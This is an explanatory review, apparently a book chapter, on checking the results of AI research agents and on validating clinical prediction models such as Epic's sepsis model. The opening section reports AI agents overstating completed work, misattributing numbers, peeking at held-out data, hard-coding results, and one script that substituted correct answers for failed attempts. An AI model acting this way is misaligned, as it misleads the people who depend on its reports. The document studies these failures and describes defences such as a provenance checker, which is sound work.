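In 90 papers, the description did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. In 23 papers, the agents used held-out data during development, so Luo and colleagues' failure to find such peeking does not extend to these agents and tasks. The instructions asked for files and records, but 128 papers lacked adequate ones.

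To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise papers by three of the agents. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goal, and the AI judge agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise failure, but criticisms alone cannot show whether it can recognise success. The scientists also did not check the judge's integrity verdicts number by number.

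### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the integrity failures and found that many were small misstatements of what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

They then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the correct result, found 47 in the agent's files but attached to something else, and could not find six. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong source.

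Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents misattribute results much more often than they invent them. One agent, for example, reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the older method it was trying to improve on. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of three.

The 81% is weaker evidence of misattribution than it appears, because an invented number may also match one in the files by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, and 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the agents' files. At that rate, if all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 46 might have matched by chance, and 47 actually matched. Altered values stay close to real results, so they may match more often than invented numbers would. Recognisable mix-ups,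 such as giving one method's score to another, are still better evidence of misattribution than the overall percentage.

Either way, software could prevent many of these errors by inserting numbers directly from the result files, so the agent never retypes them. Each value would still need to come from the correct run.

### How a provenance checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces a number in a paper to the result it describes. It works as follows:

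1. Take a number from the paper, along with the words around it or, in a table, its row, column and caption.
2. Search the agent's result files for values that round to the same number. Ignore the paper itself, the code and any notes, since writing a number there does not show that an experiment produced it.
3. Score how well the label of each matching value fits the words in the paper.
4. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.
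5. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than that of every decoy.

The score in step 3 is

score = shared words / (√words in either × √words in the paper's context)

Suppose the sentence has eight distinct words, the label has five, and they share four. Together they contain nine distinct words, so the score is 4/(√9 × √8), or 0.47.

In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The program found the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the program certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

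The table compares the program with two simpler approaches on the 211 hand-checked numbers. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the same passages and candidate matches as the human annotators.

| Method | Accepted, of 158 supported numbers | Accepted, of 53 unsupported numbers | Accepted numbers that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 | 76% |
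| Language model | About 150 | 19 | 89% |
| Provenance checker | 78 | 7 | 92% |

The 95% interval for the checker's 92% is 84% to 97%. The checker's main weakness is that it certified only about 23% of the numbers in papers not used to develop it. For a paper with 100 results, it would certify about 23, two of which might be wrong, and leave 77 for someone else to check. At least 44 of those 77 would probably be supported too, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct.

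Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using a language model to sort the uncertified numbers for human review. The two methods agreed on 52 of the numbers not used for tuning, and 51 of those were supported.

The checker also needs readable result files with informative labels. If an agent saves a result as "value_3", the checker has little to match against the text. It would also still certify an inflated score if the agent had trained its model on the test data.

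### A second judge

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same instructions and conditions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Nobody resolved the other eight, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate. Even if a different judge doubled the pass rate for the whole benchmark, about two-thirds of the papers would still fail.

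Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, which is some evidence against favouritism by GPT-6-Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra towards every group. The gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers, that could be due to chance.

The provenance checker is independent of both judges and uses no language model. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other agents. But it could process only four of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers.

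The checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, though the official judge had rated the model's integrity highly. The judge applied only two or three conditions about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that the checker had failed to certify some correct numbers because they appeared in crowded sentences.

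Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear effect of running time on integrity scores after adjusting for the agent and the problem. Longer runs had lower scores before adjustment, but this comparison was confounded because the faster agents were also the better ones.

### A society of 936 agents

Agents did better at catching errors in a much larger project. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers and reviewed one another's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but the agents were supposed to do all the coding and editing. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their supporting files.

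In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. Agents that recomputed headline results from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. Just 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents do not seem to have pursued only positive results. These figures do not show how many errors remained.

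One laboratory's agents founded a journal, where 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total. Most referees read only the text. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. Journals that relied on such referees could penalise authors for disclosing limitations.

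Reviews improved when the agents examined the code. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

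Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 "major" criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 "minor" ones (20%). The labels gave some indication of which criticisms mattered, but an author who ignored every minor one would have missed many serious problems.

The society's results are hard to compare with those from *Into the Unknown*. The society's agents often worked on test problems they had built themselves, whereas Lee and colleagues' agents had to meet conditions set by an outside scientist. Most of the society's experiments also used fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

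Agents often misinterpreted their results even when the numbers were correct. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof of no effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one study, a plot showed thousands of server errors as a "collapse" in performance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. The evidence for this is limited. Two Gemini models made the comparison from text alone, and all 21 text-only judge setups tested in the study failed a basic check with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

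Text-only AI reviewers may still be useful. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But no reviewer, human or AI, can find a discarded run or a coding error that left no trace in the text.

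### Proof checkers and laboratory tests

Mathematicians have a stronger safeguard in proof checkers such as Lean, programs that accept a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Ding and colleagues contrast this with research in which a language model's own judgement is often the main check.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For example, a mistaken definition could describe objects that do not exist, in which case Lean would accept almost any claim about them. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, points to a gap between the Lean version and the stated theorem in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication. Torres also describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof from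 a formally verified one that nobody yet understands, so that people can learn why the statement is true.

Proof checking also saves time only on the parts of a study that someone has formalised. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs within weeks. The research team estimates that reviewing all this material would take months.

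In biology, rerunning the code can show that a pattern is in the data, but researchers need a physical test to learn what it does in a living cell. Some predictions can be tested fairly directly. For example, a protein binder is designed to attach to a particular target, so a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it attaches. Two outside laboratories tested binders designed by Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

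Physical measurements also need interpretation. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, though critics later questioned how it had identified them. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues classed as running a closed research loop, only one had an externally validated check within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

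### The disputed enzyme finding

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that nobody knew what the new system did as of early October.

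Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's viral DNA finding "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes this as a dispute over priority. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

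The dispute is about how the agents arrived at the finding, not whether the DNA pattern exists. The Copenhagen work makes the pattern more likely to be real if the two teams worked independently, but the agreement would be much weaker evidence if the agents or their operators had drawn on that work. A complete record of the prompts, human instructions and sources the agents used could help settle the dispute.

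Other researchers can check the pattern by repeating the search, but they may repeat any errors in the records. Anthropic warns that agents can mistake partial genomes for complete ones or accidentally mix records from two databases. Searching separately collected samples would be a better test.

To find out what the enzymes do, a laboratory would have to produce them and measure their activity. It could then disable the part thought to be responsible and see whether the activity stops. A second laboratory should be able to get the same result from the published instructions.

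## Testing a clinical model where it will be used

A hospital can't assume that a model's published accuracy will hold for its own patients. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the American company Epic's patient-record system. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, saves lives. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

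### Version 1 and its antibiotic orders

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A team at the University of Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. But later tests gave similar results, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the pooled AUC at 0.65.

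Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies.

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis, a form of leakage described earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of this leakage in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, using each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times.

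| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before doctors placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its use of the orders only partly explains this, because a patient's record also holds less information early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

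### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four American health systems after each had tuned the model locally and switched it on. To compare the systems fairly, they found the threshold in each that would flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

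| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it had largely corrected version 1's main fault.

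The thresholds did not transfer between sites, though. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A higher AUC did not guarantee that more of the alerts were correct, either. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals also treat more complex patients. Version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

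The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches only 42% of all cases there.

The accuracy figures may be slightly too high because the alerts were live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that any such effect was small.

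### Evaluation per patient and per prediction

Both versions produce hundreds of scores during a long stay, so researchers have to decide what counts as one test of the model. In a per-patient evaluation, each hospitalisation counts once, usually through its highest score. In a per-prediction evaluation, every score counts, and each is correct if it matches whether sepsis begins within a set time.

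In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They used version 2 with an alert threshold of 25 and no local tuning. For the per-prediction evaluation, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

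| Evaluation at Tufts | AUC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient result measures how well the model separates patients who will develop sepsis during their stay from those who won't, which is relevant to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis in the next few hours, and the per-prediction result describes this better. For example, if a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert counts as a success when the highest score at any time before onset is used, but as a false alarm when sepsis must begin within eight hours of the alert.

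Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the per-prediction AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence more useful ones closer to onset. Staff would still have had some warning, since every silence starts with an alert. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low.

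### How the highest score flatters a model

Clinicians can't know a patient's highest score until the stay is over. Researchers who use that score are relying on hindsight, and they may have more scores to choose from in one group than in another. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours.

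Suppose a worthless model gives each patient a random score every hour, and patients are compared by their highest scores. A patient with sepsis has eight scores in the window, and a patient without it has four before going home. The highest of the 12 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the patient with sepsis 8 times out of 12, which gives the model an AUC of 0.67.

Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the true effect is smaller. The per-patient method can also make a model look worse, because a patient without sepsis who stays for a week has many chances to get a high score. But it gives the model another advantage by excluding false alerts more than eight hours before a patient's sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the method tends to make models look better than they are.

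### Higher per-prediction results elsewhere

The fall to 0.62 did not recur in other health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern United States.

| Health system | Local training | Time limit | AUC per patient | AUC per prediction |
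|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts | No | 8 hours | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 8 hours | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues' four systems | Yes | 12 hours | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |

Local training is one possible reason for the difference, but the studies also calculated the AUC differently. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, then averaged the results. The other two teams appear to have pooled predictions from all hours. Pooling raises the AUC because high scores and sepsis are both concentrated near arrival. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of arrival. A model that gave every patient a high score on arrival and a low one later would have an hour-by-hour AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but a pooled AUC above 0.5.

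The Tufts evaluation also left out the first two hours, and its average is less stable because only 290 cases began after the first 12 hours. The definitions of sepsis differed too. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the gap local training explains.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, the per-prediction AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68% of the encounters, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. The per-patient AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

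### Prevalence and false alarms

At Tufts, 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, and a threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Among 10,000 such hospitalisations:

- 330 involve sepsis, and the model flags 62% of them, or about 205.
- 9,670 do not, and the model wrongly flags 12.4% of them, or about 1,199.
- The positive predictive value is 205/(205 + 1,199), or about 14.5%.

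The table shows what happens if prevalence changes while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Prevalence of sepsis | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20 |
| 3.3% | 14.5% | 6 |
| 7% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.8 |

Sensitivity and specificity also change with the mix of patients. The results by age at Tufts show how much this can matter.

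| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

In the oldest group, 14% of alerts were correct, compared with 23% in the youngest. Based on prevalence alone, the expected figures were 27% and 3%. Older patients tend to get higher scores whether or not they develop sepsis, so a single threshold flags nearly a third of the older patients without it.

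### Subgroup checks

The same table shows why a hospital should check subgroups before using a model. Overall sensitivity was 62%, but the model missed about two-thirds of cases in patients under 34. That group had only 54 cases, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 22% to 48%, though even its upper end is well below 62%. The hospital could lower the threshold for younger patients, which would also produce more false alerts.

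Tuttle and colleagues found similar performance across sexes and racial groups. Wong and colleagues found that differences between groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, these checks can miss the model's failures there, because the definitions of sepsis require staff to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. The overlooked cases count as patients without sepsis, so the model is scored as correct when it fails to flag them.

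### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data, but staff don't see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for observing a model under real conditions without affecting care. A silent trial also keeps alerts from changing the treatment that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 of their own encounters from early 2023, froze it, and recorded its scores from March to August 2024. Testing it on later encounters matched how the hospitals would use it. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before the trial, so that it can't pick the one that gives the best result.

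A silent trial needs enough cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. With 100 cases of sepsis, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 62% is nearly 10 percentage points. At a prevalence of 3.3%, collecting 100 cases takes about 3,000 hospitalisations. Some hospitals also cannot run a silent trial of a replacement model. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the sites relied on the alerts for patient care.

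Hospitals have little formal guidance on running silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that these trials vary widely in method and reporting. A silent trial also can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

### Recalibration and local training

A sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with how often sepsis occurred, the average gap was 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so the average gap was larger than the average risk.

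Recalibration uses local outcomes to correct the probabilities. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the hospital's own data:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

Changing *a* raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and a *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 6% at a hospital where the true rate is 3%. Recalibration would roughly halve everyone's odds, so a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would become about 11% (odds of 1 to 8).

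When *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't improve the AUC. Local training can improve it because it changes the weight given to each input. The available studies don't show how much local training helps version 2. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites trained the model locally, so they had no results without local training for comparison, and Tuttle and colleagues tested the model only without local training.

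### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more cases but gives staff more alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9. It caught 82% of sepsis cases a median of 3.4 hours before onset, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those involved sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, that would be about 250 flagged patients a day. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. It flagged 36% of them, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis.

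Balancing sensitivity against specificity gives a percentage point of each equal value. But there were about 33 encounters without sepsis for every one with it, so losing a point of specificity adds far more false alerts than gaining a point of sensitivity adds true ones. Equal weighting also leaves out how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary check.

### Net benefit at the bedside

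Net benefit, used earlier to judge the ovarian tumour model, takes both into account:

net benefit = true alerts/N − (false alerts/N) × p/(1 − p)

Here *N* is the number of patients, and *p* is the lowest risk at which staff think a check is worthwhile. As with the tumour model, a *p* of 10% means accepting nine false alerts to catch one case. The table applies the formula to the per-patient results at Tufts, with a threshold of 25. Alerting nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

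| False alerts staff would accept per true alert | *p* | Net benefit of the model, per 1,000 patients | Net benefit of checking everyone, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 19 | 5% | 14.0 | −18.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 7.0 | −74.6 |
| 4 | 20% | −9.6 | −209.0 |

The net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value is higher than *p*, so the choice between the two evaluations matters here too. If each patient counts once, the model produces six false alerts per true one. At this threshold, the net benefit is then positive for staff who would accept nine, but staff who would accept only four would be better off without the model. If every prediction counts, the model produces 24 false alerts per true one, and the net benefit is negative even for staff who would accept nine.

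A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of *p*, with the alert threshold adjusted to match each value. Dutta and colleagues' curves showed a benefit only at low values of *p*, where false alerts matter little. As with the tumour model, this benefit was calculated rather than observed.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, list causes such as new laboratory equipment, a different mix of patients, and changes in treatment or in how staff code diagnoses. They write that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after installation. The results of the federal survey described earlier are more favourable, but they could include hospitals that checked a single model once.

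Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for about five and a half months and detected no drift. Their data averaged more than 240 sepsis cases a week. A hospital with ten cases a week could not do this reliably, because its weekly sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. It would need to combine several months of data, so it would notice a decline later.

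Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would also stay the same if a software update halved them all. A hospital can spot this quickly by tracking the number of alerts and the distribution of scores, without waiting to find out who developed sepsis. Abdelqader and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often staff override alerts and how quickly they act on them. Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts, because successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong.

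### Whether tests at other hospitals still count

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that hospitals should stop treating a model's success elsewhere as the decisive test. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it without letting its predictions affect care, tune it if necessary, and keep repeating the evaluation after it goes live. Many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology, so they would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

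*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913. The expected range in a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983, which is too wide for any hospital to rely on the average.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, agree that performance changes with patients, measurements and time, but they want more external studies, as well as monitoring and updating, so that researchers can measure how much it varies. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that a model built for one hospital needs mainly local tests,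 while one meant for many hospitals needs tests across institutions.

The history of version 1 is a good reason to keep external tests. The Michigan team got a different result partly because it defined sepsis differently, so a hospital that had repeated Epic's method on its own patients could have missed the problem. The published result also warned other hospitals, which would otherwise each have had to discover the problem themselves.

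Version 2 is trained locally, so Wong and colleagues' four sites were running four differently tuned models. Their results show how well Epic's method of building and tuning a model works, rather than how accurate any one model is. A fifth hospital can use the range of 0.82 to 0.92 to decide whether version 2 is worth trying, but it can't take its alert threshold from that study. A small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year will depend more on outside results, because it may need a full year to collect 100 cases of its own.

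## Predictions that change care, and trials of their effect

A model can pass every local test and still leave patients worse off. Those tests compare predictions with outcomes, but staff who act on a prediction may change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two clinical examples. A warning that a patient will probably be readmitted soon can prompt extra help that keeps the patient at home, which makes the warning wrong. Doctors may also withdraw life support because of a forecast of death, and the patient then dies as predicted.

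### When a model causes the outcome it predicts

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model can harm patients even when its AUC holds steady or rises. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

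The table works through this with invented numbers. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours and doubles it with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone had radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 | 100 (no longer treated) |
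| AUC | | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 people who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60. Afterwards, 300 of the 400 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 400 of the 600 people who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71. The model became better at telling survivors from non-survivors even though 100 more people died within six months.

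Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in this situation if the treatment harms neither group. In their simulations, which also included treatments that help some patients and harm others, some harmful treatment rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The proof holds however accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC in an external validation does not rule out harm.

A calibration check would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But a hospital that responds by updating the model can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance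 for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out that the treatment could now save such patients.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where a patient would have died anyway but dies sooner, or in another way, because doctors acted on the prediction. Nobody can then learn from the death whether the prediction was right.

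### What unchanged calibration means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also conclude that a model is useless for treatment decisions if its predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after staff start using it. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, and 30% of them have the outcome in both periods. Either staff treated these patients as they had before, or the change in treatment did not change how often the outcome occurred.

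The proof assumes that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. With more features, unchanged calibration shows only that the average outcome among patients with the same prediction has not changed. For example, if 200 patients share a predicted risk of 30%, a new treatment could lower the risk to 20% for half of them and raise it to 40% for the other half. The model would stay calibrated even though the treatment had changed every patient's risk.

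"Useless" is also too strong, because the result covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them.

A hospital can only estimate calibration. With 200 patients at a predicted risk of 30%, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a real fall to 25% could go unnoticed. A benefit could also be hidden if patients became sicker in ways the model does not record. Unchanged calibration is a good reason to check whether staff are using the model, but not proof that the model is worthless.

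### Success that looks like failure

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which a warning can look like a false alarm in the data because treatment prevented the predicted event. For example, a model warns that a ward patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, staff give fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure stays stable.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for 500 patients and a 10% risk for another 500. Staff treat the first group and halve its risk, which prevents 100 cases. The model now seems to overestimate that group's risk by a factor of two, and its AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off. If the hospital retrained the model instead, the new version would predict a 20% risk for these patients. Staff who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would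 then stop treating this group, and its risk would return to 40%.

The same change in AUC can therefore accompany benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues identify when each occurs, under the assumptions of their first result.

| Practice before the model | Whom staff treat with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
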